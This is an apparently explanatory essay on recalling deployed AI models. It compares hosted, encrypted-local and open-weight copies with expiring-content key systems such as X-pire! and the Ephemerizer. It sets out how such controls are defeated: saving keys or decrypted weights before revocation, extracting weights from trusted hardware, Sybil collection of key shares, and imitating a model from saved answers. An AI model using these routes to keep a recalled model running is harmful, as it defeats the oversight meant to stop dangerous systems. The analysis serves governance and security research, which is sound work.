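# Recalling deployed AI models: what expiring content controlled by a key server shows

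## What it means to recall an AI model

Recalling an AI model means ending its use after it has reached users. Suppose a developer learns that one of its widely used models is dangerous, perhaps because someone has found a reliable way to get instructions for a weapon out of it. The developer wants the model to stop working everywhere the same day. Its chances of success depend on where the copies are and what each copy needs in order to run, and very little on how capable the model is.

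The idea of such a recall goes back at least to 2023, when the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Senator Richard Blumenthal discussed it at a US Senate hearing on AI regulation. O'Brien and colleagues, who mention the hearing in *Deployment Corrections* (2023), worried that developers will hesitate to switch off a model that customers depend on, and proposed a range of responses that includes milder steps. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists these responses as restricting particular users, limiting how often anyone may use the model, removing capabilities or features, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down. The milder steps are easy to carry out when every request passes through the developer's servers, the case O'Brien and colleagues had in mind, but much harder when the model runs somewhere else.

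Publishers of some digital content can already do something like a recall. They release an encrypted image or document, keep the key on a server, and end access by no longer giving out the key. Whether this could work for AI models depends on both encryption and what a model is.

### Weights, and what it takes to run a model

A trained model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs are good enough, and after that they normally stay fixed until the developer trains the model further. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), or a little over half a byte per weight.

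To run a language model, software converts the user's text into numbers and combines these with the weights in a long, fixed sequence of multiplications and additions. The result is a probability for each possible next piece of text. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the sequence. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, states that this calculation needs full access to the decrypted weights. There are methods for calculating on numbers while they stay encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged that these could not yet handle the scale and speed that AI models require.

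Running a model takes readable weights, software that carries out the right operations in the right order, and enough hardware. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs a server with eight or more of the largest AI chips, which is expensive, but a company can buy or rent one. Anyone who has all three can run the model without the developer's consent or any contact with the developer.

### Three ways a model reaches its users

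Most people use hosted models, which run on servers belonging to the developer or its cloud partners. Users send requests and get outputs, and the weights never leave the data centre. A current example is Claude Fable 5.2, which led the proprietary models on December 3, 2026, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). A developer can end the use of a hosted model by no longer answering requests for it. Anthropic did this with the earlier Claude Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the step as "recalling a commercial model".

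Some customers cannot send their data to anyone else's servers, for legal reasons or for secrecy. A developer can serve them with an encrypted local model, whose weights sit on the customer's own machine and need a key from elsewhere to run. The key goes only to a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. To get the key, the processor must first supply signed evidence of which hardware and software it is running, a check called remote attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list delivering models to customers' premises "without sharing the model with the customer" as one use of this design.

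Google sells something close to this. It entered public preview in September 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025). The customer buys a Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, in a configuration that Google has certified, and a Google technician installs the software. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then runs on the customer's premises inside confidential virtual machines, which are trusted execution environments large enough to hold a whole operating system. According to Google Cloud, the installation must stay in constant contact with Google for remote attestation, and if contact is lost for more than 30 minutes at a time, the virtual machines shut down until it returns. Google therefore keeps some control over whether the model runs, even though the customer owns the server. It is less clear whether Google has this control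 in the other version of its on-premises platform, which Shirodkar (2025), in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*, describes as air-gapped, because a machine cut off from outside networks cannot stay in contact with Google.

The remaining way is to give users the weights in readable form. A developer may do this under contract with a single customer, or it may publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. (Many people call these models "open source", but Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) distinguishes the two terms because developers who publish weights rarely publish a full account of the training data.) The strongest open-weight model in December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the company put the weights on Hugging Face, a public site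 for sharing models, so that others could run the model independently. Huawei announced at about the same time that its AI chips would support the model, so anyone who has the weights also has a choice of hardware.

Open-weight models can also be small enough to run on a phone. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model stored on the device, without a signal. Even a request to stop using that model would not reach them until the phone was next online.

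One model can reach users in more than one of these ways. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot AI announced the model as a hosted service, available that day in its apps and through its programming interface, and promised to release the full weights by November 4. Until it published the weights, Moonshot could have ended all public use of Kimi K3.1 Pro by switching off the service. Now that the weights are public, it can still switch off the service, but downloaded copies will keep working. It is therefore more accurate to ask whether a developer can recall a particular copy than whether it can recall a model.

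The difficulty extends to strong, recent models. For each major open-weight release, Raschka looked up how much earlier a publicly available proprietary model had first reached the same score on a common index. Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score 64 days before Kimi's release. If that level of ability had turned out to be dangerous, Anthropic could have shut down its own model at any point in those two months, but after November 4 nobody could have shut down every copy of Moonshot's.

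### Expiry, revocation, withdrawal and recall

People use several words for taking a product away from its users, and the differences matter on the Friday evening.

Expiry ends access at a time fixed in advance, as when a magazine subscription lapses. Revocation ends access through a later decision, before any expiry date, as when a bank cancels a stolen card. The thief still has the card, and its printed expiry date may be years away, but the next payment fails because the shop's terminal requests approval from the bank and the bank declines. Revocation works only if the terminal contacts the bank, so a terminal that accepts small payments offline may let the cancelled card through.

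Withdrawing a product stops further supply, while recalling it is an attempt to deal with the units already sold. A shop that takes a faulty kettle off the shelf has withdrawn it, but the kettles it sold last month are still in people's kitchens. When a carmaker recalls a model with bad brakes, it writes to the owners and asks them to bring their cars in. Unless it can stop the cars remotely, the result depends on whether it can find the owners and whether they respond.

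For AI models, "recall" is best used as the broad term for any measure meant to end the use of a model or system already in users' hands. Revocation is a quick way to carry out a recall. It suits copies that, like a bank card, need outside approval each time they are used, such as hosted models and encrypted local models that need a key from a server. Expiry doesn't help a developer who needs to stop a model immediately, unless the expiry date happens to fall then, but a developer could set very short periods and keep renewing them. Withdrawal is available for every kind of model but achieves the least. For example, Moonshot could delete the Kimi weights from its Hugging Face page, which would stop new downloads from that page but wouldn't affect existing copies.

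An owner who hands back a recalled car no longer has it, but someone who deletes a file of readable weights on request may have kept another copy, and the developer has no dependable way to find out.

### The definitions in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act defines both "recall" and "withdrawal". Point 16 in the European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of the Act's definitions, describes a recall as "any measure aiming to achieve" a system's return to the provider, its "taking out of service", or "disabling the use" of it. This applies to systems that the provider has already "made available to deployers". Point 17 describes a withdrawal as any measure aiming to prevent a system "in the supply chain" from "being made available on the market". In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed some of the Act's other definitions but left these two as they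 were, as a version of *Article 3* with the changes marked confirms.

Under point 16, a measure counts as a recall if it aims to end a system's use. A provider that asks every business customer to delete its copy has therefore carried out a recall, even if half of them ignore the request. This is reasonable for product law, since some owners have always failed to respond to recalls, but it means that a recall can meet the definition and still leave a dangerous model running. The definition also applies only to systems made available to deployers, whom the Act defines as those using a system under their own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. Read literally, it does not cover a system that only private users hold.

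More importantly, both definitions cover AI systems and neither mentions models. The omission seems deliberate, since the same article names both systems and general-purpose models when it defines "placing on the market" and "making available on the market". Under the Act, a general-purpose model is one that others can build into many different systems, and a general-purpose system is one based on such a model. For example, a customer-service chatbot that runs on Kimi K3.1 Pro is a system, and the file of weights underneath it is the model. A provider that disables the chatbot has recalled the system as point 16 describes, but the weights are still as usable as before, by that provider or anyone else who has them. Other articles give the Commission powers over general-purpose models, but Article 3 does not define what recalling one would involve.

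### Why a small key can stand in for a large file

Encryption lets you give someone a file and still decide whether they can use it. In symmetric encryption, the kind normally used for large files, a program scrambles the file using a key, which is a string of random bits, and the same key unscrambles it. Without the key, the scrambled file is useless. A common key length is 256 bits, which allows $2^{256}$ possible keys, or about $10^{77}$. A machine that tried a billion billion keys per second would need around $10^{51}$ years to find the right one. Attackers therefore look for a flaw in the method or, more often, a key that someone has left unprotected.

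The key is also tiny, at 256 bits, or 32 bytes. The weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes, nearly 50 billion times as much. If Moonshot had published the weights only in encrypted form, it could have let anyone copy the file to any number of machines without tracking the copies, then made them all useless at once by erasing the key. It would have needed to control only the key instead of the file, and 32 bytes on one server are far easier to guard than 1.56 terabytes on thousands.

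This holds only against people who have never had the file in readable form. Once a machine has decrypted the file, anyone who copies the decrypted version no longer needs the key. The machine must decrypt a model's weights every time it runs the model, because it cannot compute on encrypted weights. An encrypted local model therefore has readable weights inside the customer's own hardware for as long as it runs, and only the trusted execution environment keeps the customer from accessing them.

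## How expiring content with a key server works

People who post photographs online may later want them gone, but other sites will have copied them by then. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, who studies internet governance, proposed attaching an expiry date to data and requiring every server to respect it. Backes, Backes and colleagues (2011), in *X-pire!*, thought this would fail because many server operators make money by keeping and spreading data, a law binding all of them seemed unattainable, and it is hard to check whether a server has deleted something. Their system, built at Saarland University in Germany, needs no cooperation from the sites that store the pictures. It encrypts each picture before upload and stores the key elsewhere.

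X-pire! has three parts: a program for publishing a picture, a program for viewing it, and a key server. The first two are plug-ins for the Firefox browser. Facebook or Flickr stores the encrypted picture as it would any other.

### Publishing, viewing and updating a picture

Suppose Anna wants a party photograph on Facebook to be visible until the end of June. Her plug-in logs in to the key server and asks for a key. The server generates a 256-bit key $k$ and sends it back, and the plug-in uses it to encrypt the photograph $d$:

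$$c = E_k(d)$$

Next the plug-in computes a hash of the encrypted file, $h = H(c)$. A hash is a short fingerprint, here also 256 bits long, that changes completely if even one bit of the file changes. The plug-in sends the server this hash, the expiry date, and a description to help Anna find the entry later. The server stores these with the key and replies with a key ID. The plug-in then packs the encrypted photograph, the key ID and the key server's address into a valid JPEG image, and Anna uploads it.

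Packing the encrypted data into a picture took the most work. Social networks recompress the pictures they receive, which does little harm to a photograph but ruins an encrypted file, because decryption needs every bit intact. Backes and colleagues hid the encrypted data in the two most significant bits of each brightness value, where compression does least damage, and added an error-correcting code that could repair a block that had lost up to 12.5% of its data. This worked only for the compression the sites were using at the time. Facebook later switched to a kind of JPEG that X-pire! did not support, according to *Plugging in Trust and Privacy* (Gerling, 2014), a dissertation by one of X-pire!'s designers.

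When Ben opens Anna's page, his plug-in finds the protected picture, reads the key ID and the server's address from it, and computes the hash of the encrypted data. It sends the ID and the hash to the key server. If the expiry date has passed, the server returns an error. Otherwise it checks that the hash matches and, if Anna has chosen to require it, has Ben solve a Captcha, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Then it sends the key. The plug-in decrypts the photograph on Ben's computer and shows it in place of the encrypted one. Anyone without the plug-in sees a notice with a link to download it.

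Anna can change a key's expiry date at any time on the key server's web page, which lists her keys. She can move the date earlier or later, or set it to the present to revoke access immediately. She can also publish a picture without a date and choose one later. After expiry or revocation, the next request for the key fails, but the file on Facebook and any copies elsewhere are unchanged. If she prepared an album under one description, its pictures share a key and a date, so she can only end access to all of them together.

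### Why one server, and why it holds only keys

The key server does little work because it stores keys rather than pictures. Facebook stores the encrypted pictures, and the server only looks up a short record and returns a short answer. By Gerling's figures, the largest encrypted picture that fitted into a Facebook image was 87,750 bytes, about 2,700 times the size of its 32-byte key.

Backes and colleagues tested how much load the key server could handle on an ordinary office computer with a two-core processor and 4 gigabytes of memory. It handled about 3,000 requests per second, with the processor at 90 to 100% of capacity. In a separate test, they opened about 820,000 sessions before the server software filled the 2 gigabytes of memory set aside for it and stopped responding. These benchmarks are generous, because all the requests in the speed test belonged to one session and the session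 count is a rough upper bound. Still, 3,000 requests per second is about 260 million a day.

The choice of a single central server had more to do with security. While pictures are still visible, somebody could write a program that collects millions of their keys and saves them for later. A central server can make that harder. It requires the hash, which only someone who has the encrypted picture can compute, so a collector must download every picture to get its tiny key. It also limits how many keys any one internet address, or range of addresses, can request. With the optional Captchas, a person must solve one for each picture or album. These measures are aimed at bulk collection and would not stop Ben, who has already downloaded the picture, needs only one key and can solve a Captcha.

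Users also have to trust the central server's operator, which holds every key. Backes and colleagues argued that a dedicated operator has no business reason to misuse the keys and would lose its reputation if it did. They also released the server software so that others, including Anna, could run their own. In *Digital eraser*, a report on the launch from the German broadcaster DW, Mayer-Schönberger said the single server worried him more than the copying of pictures, because hackers could attack it.

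Backes and colleagues trace X-pire!'s basic design to a 1996 backup system by Dan Boneh and Richard Lipton. A start-up called Disappearing Inc. applied the design to email. Buggernut wrote in *This Email Will Self Destruct*, an October 1999 post on the technology forum Slashdot, that the sender could set a key to last from a few seconds to years. The company's key manager created a key for each message and gave it to any reader who sent the right key ID, much as X-pire!'s server did later.

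### The Ephemerizer and the captured ship

Radia Perlman, a computer scientist then at Sun Microsystems, disliked that the key manager in Disappearing Inc.'s design had to store a separate key for every message and could read every message. *The Ephemerizer* (Perlman, 2005) proposed a server that avoids both problems.

Perlman was mainly concerned with backups. A company makes many copies of a file to avoid losing it, but those copies make it hard to be sure of deleting the file later. Encrypting the file and destroying the key helps, but the company must also back up the key, so the same problem returns on a smaller scale. Perlman proposed leaving the destruction of keys to an outside server, the Ephemerizer. It publishes a series of public keys, each with a date on which it will destroy the matching private key. Anyone can encrypt with a public key, but only the holder of the private key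 can decrypt the result.

Perlman's *File System Design with Assured Delete* applies this to a company's storage system. The system encrypts all files that expire on a given day, say 8 November 2010, with a master key $S$ specific to that day. It then encrypts its backup of $S$ with the Ephemerizer's public key for that day. On that day, the Ephemerizer destroys its private key and the storage system wipes $S$ from its working memory. After that, no backup of $S$ or of the files can be decrypted, wherever it is stored. With one key pair per day, thirty years of expiry dates require about 10,000 pairs, which all customers can share.

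If the storage system crashes before the expiry date, it needs the Ephemerizer's help to recover $S$ from the backup. Perlman arranged this so that the Ephemerizer decrypts $S$ without seeing it. One version uses RSA, a common public-key method in which encrypting means raising a number to a public power $e$ and decrypting means raising it to a private power $d$, with all arithmetic done modulo a fixed number $n$. The storage system has $S^e$ and wants $S$. It picks a random number $R$ and sends the product $S^e R^e$. The Ephemerizer applies its private power:

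$$(S^e R^e)^d = S^{ed} R^{ed} = S R \pmod n$$

The storage system divides by $R$ to recover $S$. The Ephemerizer has access only to $S$ multiplied by $R$, and without the random number $R$, that product reveals nothing about $S$. The request doesn't need to identify its sender.

Perlman's 2005 paper also contained a version without this blinding, which Nair, Dashti and colleagues found a way to defeat in *A Hybrid PKI-IBC Based Ephemerizer System*. In that version, the recipient of a message protects the exchange with the server by choosing a temporary key and sending it encrypted. An eavesdropper could copy the encrypted temporary key, submit it to the server as if it were ordinary data, and get it back decrypted. The eavesdropper could then open a recording of the server's reply to the recipient, even after the server had destroyed its own key on schedule. Reading the message would still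 require stealing the recipient's long-term key, but the eavesdropper could take years to do that. The attack doesn't break any cipher. It works because the server uses the same key pair to decrypt temporary keys and data, so using a separate key pair for each prevents it.

Sharing keys among customers means the Ephemerizer has fewer keys to manage, but no customer can make a file expire early. If the server destroyed the key for 8 November ahead of time, every other customer's files with that date would become unreadable too. Postponing expiry is easy, because the storage system can re-encrypt the file's key under a key with a later date. In X-pire!, Anna can move an expiry date earlier or later because she doesn't share her key with anyone else.

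Perlman added custom keys for data that may have to become unreadable at short notice. Each custom key belongs to one customer and covers one set of files. Her example is a spy ship that an enemy might capture, whose files depend on a custom key held by a server elsewhere. If the enemy takes the ship, the crew destroys the computer's working memory, where the system keeps keys after start-up, and the owners tell the server to lock the custom key. The enemy then has the encrypted files and the machine that used to read them, but can't read the files while the key is locked. The locked key still exists, and Perlman suggests that unlocking it might require a high-ranking person to visit the server's site.

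*Reliable Expiration of Data from a Storage System* (Perlman, 2015) adds a way to shut out one person without affecting anyone else. Suppose a company fires an administrator, Fred, who knows the system's master secret and may be able to find an old backup of its keys. The server requires proof that whoever makes a request may act for the company, so the company can cancel Fred's credential and the key will still work for his former colleagues.

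### Withholding a key and destroying it

A server can end access by refusing to hand out a key or by destroying it. Gerling mentions both as ways for X-pire! to make a picture unavailable. In the 2011 protocol, the server checks the date and, if it has passed, refuses the key and returns an error. Gerling's security analysis, however, assumes that the server deletes keys once their date has passed. Ben would get the same error message either way.

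If the server has only withheld the key, the publisher can restore access later, for example after a false alarm or when the navy gets its ship back. But a hacker who breaks into the server or a dishonest operator can also restore it, and a court can order it restored. Destroying every copy of the key prevents all of this, but it also makes mistakes permanent, which is one reason Perlman warns against deleting individual files on demand. Someone worried that an old message will turn up in a lawsuit needs the key destroyed. For an emergency stop, withholding the key is usually better, because it takes effect just as quickly and can be reversed if the order was a mistake.

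Neither has any effect on a key that the server has already handed out.

### Doing without a key server

Some designers wanted nobody to be in charge of the keys. Vanish, which Roxana Geambasu and colleagues published in 2009, splits each key into shares and scatters them across a peer-to-peer network, a large group of ordinary computers that store small pieces of data for one another. The network deletes stored data after about eight hours, and once enough shares are gone, nobody can reconstruct the key. There is also no operator for a hacker to attack or a court to compel.

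In 2010 Scott Wolchok and colleagues defeated Vanish with a Sybil attack, in which one attacker joins a network under many false identities so that other members send it data to store. *EphPub* (Castelluccia, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2010) summarises the result as showing that an attacker could collect the key shares at reasonable cost. The encryption was not broken and the network still deleted the shares on schedule, but neither protected the data once an attacker had saved the shares as they arrived. A network open to anyone cannot distinguish a collector from an ordinary member, and Vanish had no server that could have slowed the collection. Backes and colleagues thought a better network design should fix the flaw, but the threat of mass collection was one of their reasons for preferring a central server.

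Castelluccia and colleagues also objected to central servers, since everything stops if the server fails and whoever runs it can see who is viewing what. Their own system, EphPub, hides keys in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates internet names such as example.com into numerical addresses. When a DNS server looks up a name, it keeps the answer in a temporary store, or cache, for a period set by the name's owner. EphPub stores each bit of a key on a different DNS server. The publisher stores a 1 by asking the server to look up an obscure name, which puts the answer in its cache, and stores a 0 by doing nothing. The reader later checks whether each server has the answer in its cache, and records a 1 if it does and a 0 if it doesn't. Once the cached answers expire, every bit reads as 0 and the key is lost.

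The list of servers and names travels with the encrypted message, so a collector has no single network to join. But EphPub depends on servers run by strangers. Castelluccia and colleagues found 900,000 DNS servers that would answer anyone, but only a little over 10% of them cached answers properly. The publisher also has to use the lifetimes that the names' owners have set, typically one to five days. Gerling puts EphPub's limit at seven days.

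Zarras, Kohls and colleagues, in *Neuralyzer*, criticize Vanish, EphPub and the Ephemerizer for relying on a date set in advance, because people rarely know when they will want something to disappear. Their alternative, which also uses DNS caches, keeps a file readable for as long as people keep opening it. They call manual revocation "an essential fallback" for cases where such a rule gives the wrong result. X-pire! had offered manual revocation from the start, because Anna could send the order to its server.

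### What a viewer can keep

The designers of these systems acknowledge that they can't stop a recipient who wants to keep a copy. Anyone viewing a picture has both the key and the decrypted picture on a machine they control, and can save either one. Backes and colleagues state that users can always copy a decrypted image on purpose. Castelluccia and colleagues rule out protection against recipients who copy or republish content before it expires. In her slides, Perlman writes of her system, "This isn't DRM", meaning digital rights management, the technology media companies use to control what buyers do with films and music. Nair and colleagues assume a recipient who means well but can't be relied on to delete things properly.

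That last assumption holds in many real cases. In the Slashdot discussion, a commenter who claimed to have designed Disappearing Inc.'s key server protocol argued that ordinary email leaves readable copies everywhere by default, while under the new system someone would have to make an effort to keep one. An anonymous forum comment is weak evidence about the company, but the argument is sound. Most people never save most of what they see, so they lose access to it when the key stops working.

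X-pire!'s critics were concerned about people who would make the effort to get around it. *Löschen im Internet* ("Deletion on the Internet"; Federrath, 2011), the slides from a February 2011 talk by Hannes Federrath, a professor of information security at the University of Regensburg, lists the central server's weaknesses, including that it is a single point of failure and that its operator knows all the keys. Federrath thought splitting each key among several databases might help with these problems. He saw no such remedy for a dishonest viewer, because the viewer's own browser receives the key and the unencrypted picture, and neither encryption nor Captchas change that.

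Federrath's group had built a tool to prove it, called Streusand. The name is a pun on the German for grit and on the Streisand effect, in which trying to hide something draws more attention to it. When someone with the plug-in views a protected picture, a second server saves what is needed to view it again, so the picture stays available after its expiry date. The group wrote the tool in about eight hours, including the time spent working out how X-pire! functioned, and did not plan to release it. Federrath also argued that using X-pire! could do harm, and pointed to a Streusand gallery of pictures that should have disappeared long before but were now even more available online. The following year, slides from Universität Hamburg (2012), where he had moved, still presented X-pire! as a hopeless attempt.

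Backes and colleagues replied that they had never claimed to stop this kind of attack. They argued that running Streusand is no different from saving the picture and uploading it elsewhere, which no software can fully prevent, so any further protection would have to come from the law. They maintained that X-pire! still improves privacy a great deal, because one person with a simple program can collect every unprotected picture on a site, while collecting protected pictures on that scale takes a large number of ill-intentioned users or widespread malware. Gerling adds that a collector doesn't know in advance which of millions of party photographs will matter in ten years, so would have to save all of them.

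Gerling's argument works for Anna's photograph, which nobody has any reason to save in June, but not for a picture that people already know they want, such as a compromising photograph of a politician. Gerling accepts that X-pire! can't stop a targeted attack. If even one viewer keeps a copy of that picture, the expiry date becomes meaningless. Streusand also makes large-scale collection easier than Backes and colleagues suggest, because only one person has to write such a tool and everyone else can install it.

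### Copy protection with trusted hardware

Federrath's slides also explain why software alone could not solve the problem. A program runs on top of an operating system, which runs on top of hardware, and no layer can effectively protect itself from the layers below it. Whoever controls the operating system can read whatever the program reads. The only defence he described was special hardware that runs only authorised programs.

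*X-pire 2.0* (2014), by Backes, Gerling and two colleagues, takes that approach using TrustZone, a feature of the ARM processors in most smartphones. TrustZone divides a device into a "normal world", which runs the usual operating system and apps, and a "secure world" that the normal world cannot inspect. It is an early example of the trusted execution environments that developers now use to protect encrypted local models.

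Publishing works much as before, but Gerling describes a different process for viewing. When Ben's phone finds a protected picture, the browser passes the encrypted file to the secure world, which contacts the key server itself. The phone uses its own secret key, certified by the manufacturer, to prove that the request comes from an approved device. The server releases the picture's key only after this proof. The secure world decrypts the picture and sends it straight to the phone's built-in screen, so Ben can see it, but neither he nor his operating system can copy the file, save the key or take a screenshot. The secure world may keep the key to speed up later viewings, but it then needs a tamper-resistant clock to discard the key on time.

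The original X-pire! server checked the date and whether the requester had the file. The new server also checks what kind of device will receive the key, in a simpler form of remote attestation. The certificate identifies the hardware, and the server relies on that hardware to run only approved code.

This answers Streusand only if the code in the secure world is free of errors, the attacker cannot extract secrets from the chip in a laboratory, and the screen is part of the device. With an external monitor, someone could record the signal on the cable. Backes and colleagues could not test whether real devices would meet these conditions, because manufacturers had locked TrustZone and the team could find no openly programmable hardware. Their prototype imitated the secure world in ordinary software, so, as Gerling acknowledges, it gave no security guarantees.

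Even a perfect version could not stop Ben from photographing the screen with another camera, and that copy is usually good enough for a party picture.

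## The argument from expiring images to AI models

Ben's camera defeats X-pire! because anyone who views a picture sees all of it and can copy it. With a model, Ben could save every answer it gave him, but he would need the model again to answer a new question, and the developer could then refuse him access. In this respect, a key server suits models better than photographs.

The argument for recalling models this way has four premises:

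1. The model cannot run without something the developer controls, such as a key or a server.
2. The user has to ask for it again and again.
3. Between requests, the user keeps nothing that would let the model run.
4. A refusal reaches every copy.

Therefore, the developer can end all use of the model at will.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true, although each user can carry on until the next request. If a premise is false for one copy, that copy may keep running. Whether the premises are true depends on how the model reached its users:

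| Premise | Picture in X-pire! | Hosted model | Encrypted local model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Needs something the developer or publisher controls | Yes, the key | Yes, the servers | Yes, the key | No |
| 2. User must keep asking | Yes, at each viewing | Yes, for every answer | Depends on how long a key lasts | No |
| 3. User keeps nothing usable | No | Yes, barring theft or imitation | Only while the hardware keeps its secrets | No |
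| 4. Refusal reaches every copy | Every encrypted copy, but no saved ones | Yes, if cloud partners comply | Not machines that can run offline | No |

### What each premise requires

An X-pire! picture and an encrypted local model both depend on a key. The developer of a hosted model controls much more than a key, because it has the weights, the software and the machines. A developer that publishes readable weights keeps no control over the copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that the developer has no central point from which to see how people use a downloaded model, and calls the model "impossible to retract".

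In *OML*, Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to let anyone run a model on their own machine but require the owner's permission for every input. The user sends the owner a short code $h(x)$ computed from the input $x$. The owner uses a secret key $k$ to compute a permission token, $p_x = \sigma(h(x), k)$, and the model should give good answers only when it receives the right token. Putting a check in front of an ordinary model doesn't enforce this, because anyone who can read the weights and the code can delete the check. Cheng and colleagues prove that a secure version is possible if indistinguishability obfuscation, a very strong way of scrambling programs, exists for the models in question. The version they built combines fingerprints hidden in the model with economic penalties, which may deter unauthorised use but can't prevent it.

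A system can depend on a key server and still contact it rarely. X-pire!'s plug-in requests keys whenever someone opens a page with protected pictures. Perlman rejected contacting the server each time someone opened a file, because it would be slow. Her storage system gets its master keys when it starts up, keeps them in memory and then runs without the server. She expected a customer to contact the server perhaps once every few years. That is fine for backups, but the server cannot stop a machine between contacts. A hosted model is at the other extreme, since every message is a new request. The designer of an encrypted local model has to choose an interval between these extremes, such as Google's limit of 30 minutes without contact.

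The premise that users keep nothing is false for pictures, as X-pire!'s designers accepted from the start, but it is much safer for hosted models, whose users never receive the weights. Somebody could still steal the weights from the data centre. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

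The protection that encryption gives a local model depends on the customer's hardware. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes a design in which a licensing server issues a key that only one device can unwrap, and that device loads the weights without saving them to disk. A copy of the encrypted file won't run on another machine, but the readable weights are still inside the first machine while the model is running. In *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) studied models on devices that an attacker may be able to take apart, such as drones and health monitors. They expect an attacker with enough resources to extract something from a captured device, though it may only be the encrypted file or an imitation of the model rather than usable weights.

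The main strength of a key server is that revoking a key affects copies wherever they are. When Anna revokes a key, every encrypted copy of her photograph becomes unreadable, even on websites she has never heard of. The same would be true of encrypted weights, except on machines that already have the key and can run without contacting the server. Revoking a key has no effect on weights that are already readable. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) list what a developer can do with a model it hosts, such as limiting use, revoking access, updating safeguards and discontinuing the model, and observe that a download removes each of these powers "with respect to that copy". People also modify downloaded models, combine them with others and upload the results, so the developer could not locate every copy even with a complete list of downloads.

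### Saved answers

The strongest argument for recall is that people need to run a model repeatedly, but this argument has two limits. The first is that some users need only one answer. If a model has already given someone workable instructions for a weapon, switching it off doesn't take back those instructions, just as an image's expiry doesn't undo what a viewer has already seen.

The other is that enough saved answers can amount to a copy. A user can collect a model's answers and train a new model to imitate them. Cheng and colleagues give a formula for how many answers are enough. Suppose the user has the model's answers to $N$ randomly chosen inputs and picks, from a family of models that includes the original, the one that fits them best. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its average squared error on new inputs will be at most $\varepsilon$, provided that

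$$N \ge C\,\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $d$ measures how flexible the family of models is, and $C$ is a constant. If $d$ were about 2.8 trillion, the number of weights in Kimi K3, the formula would give about $3 \times 10^{16}$ times $C$ answers for an error of 0.01. That many would be sufficient, but fewer may be enough. Someone who wants to imitate only one dangerous skill may need far fewer.

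So even a hosted model does not fully satisfy the premise that users keep nothing. A developer can at least slow imitation by limiting how many answers each user gets, much as X-pire! limited requests for keys. Such limits work because an imitator needs many answers, just as a collector of photographs needs many keys.

### One file worth stealing

X-pire!'s hash check, rate limits and Captchas add a little work or delay for each picture, which becomes prohibitive for someone collecting millions of pictures of little value. An encrypted model, however, may have a single key, which every paying customer's machine is entitled to request. A customer who planned to extract the weights would then need only one request, so a limit of one a day would not slow them down, and solving a Captcha would be little work to obtain a model that was very expensive to train.

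Once one person has a readable copy, others can get it without contacting the key server. In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, Biddle, England and colleagues described how this happens with music and films. They assumed that any widely distributed work reaches some users in a form they can copy, that users will copy it if they can and it interests them, and that fast connections link users. Copy protection therefore has to withstand its most expert attacker, because everyone else can download the copy that attacker releases. The size of a large model is only a small obstacle. Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, takes about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second.

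Biddle and colleagues were writing about goods sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous buyers, and they explicitly excluded military and industrial secrets. The weights of a hosted model are an industrial secret, so the argument has little bearing on them. Encrypted local models fall between mass-market goods and industrial secrets. Their customers may be a few hundred companies that the developer knows by name and can sue, which should make leaks rarer than they were for songs. A leaked model may also spread less. According to Biddle and colleagues, a copying network needs, among other things, playback devices that everybody owns, and few people own a server with eight of the largest AI chips. But many more people can rent one, and a model small enough to run on a phone doesn't need one.

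Even a low risk per customer adds up. Suppose that 100 companies have an encrypted local model and that each has a 1% chance of getting the weights out, independently of the others. On average, 99 of the 100 will have nothing they can use after the developer revokes the key. But the chance that at least one company has a readable copy is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

With 1,000 companies, the chance of at least one leak is above 99.9%. These figures are only an illustration. Real leaks would not be independent, because customers with the same processor share its flaws, so a single flaw could expose every copy at once.

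A leak can also be a reason to recall the copies that are still under control. Oesch and colleagues point out that someone with an extracted model can use it to find inputs that fool the same model on other devices. If thieves extracted the model from one drone, revoking the key for the rest of the fleet would not affect the stolen copy, but it could still protect people who depend on the other drones, if grounding them is safe.

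### When the reader is the opponent

Perlman trusted the storage system to read every file until its expiry date. She worried that an enemy, a thief or a court might get hold of old backups after that date. In her example of the captured ship, the crew is on the owners' side. Locking the key would not be enough unless the crew also wiped the computer's memory, which still holds the keys the computer fetched at start-up.

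In a recall, a customer who wants to keep using a dangerous model has every reason to save the key or the weights before the order comes, rather than wipe them. Perlman's system wouldn't stop this. She says it could be combined with a tamper-proof reader, a device that lets people use the data only as intended, but such a reader is not part of her design. A developer that expects resistance therefore needs both a server that can withhold the key and hardware that keeps the customer from saving what the key unlocks. X-pire!'s designers reached the same conclusion when they turned to trusted hardware for their second version.

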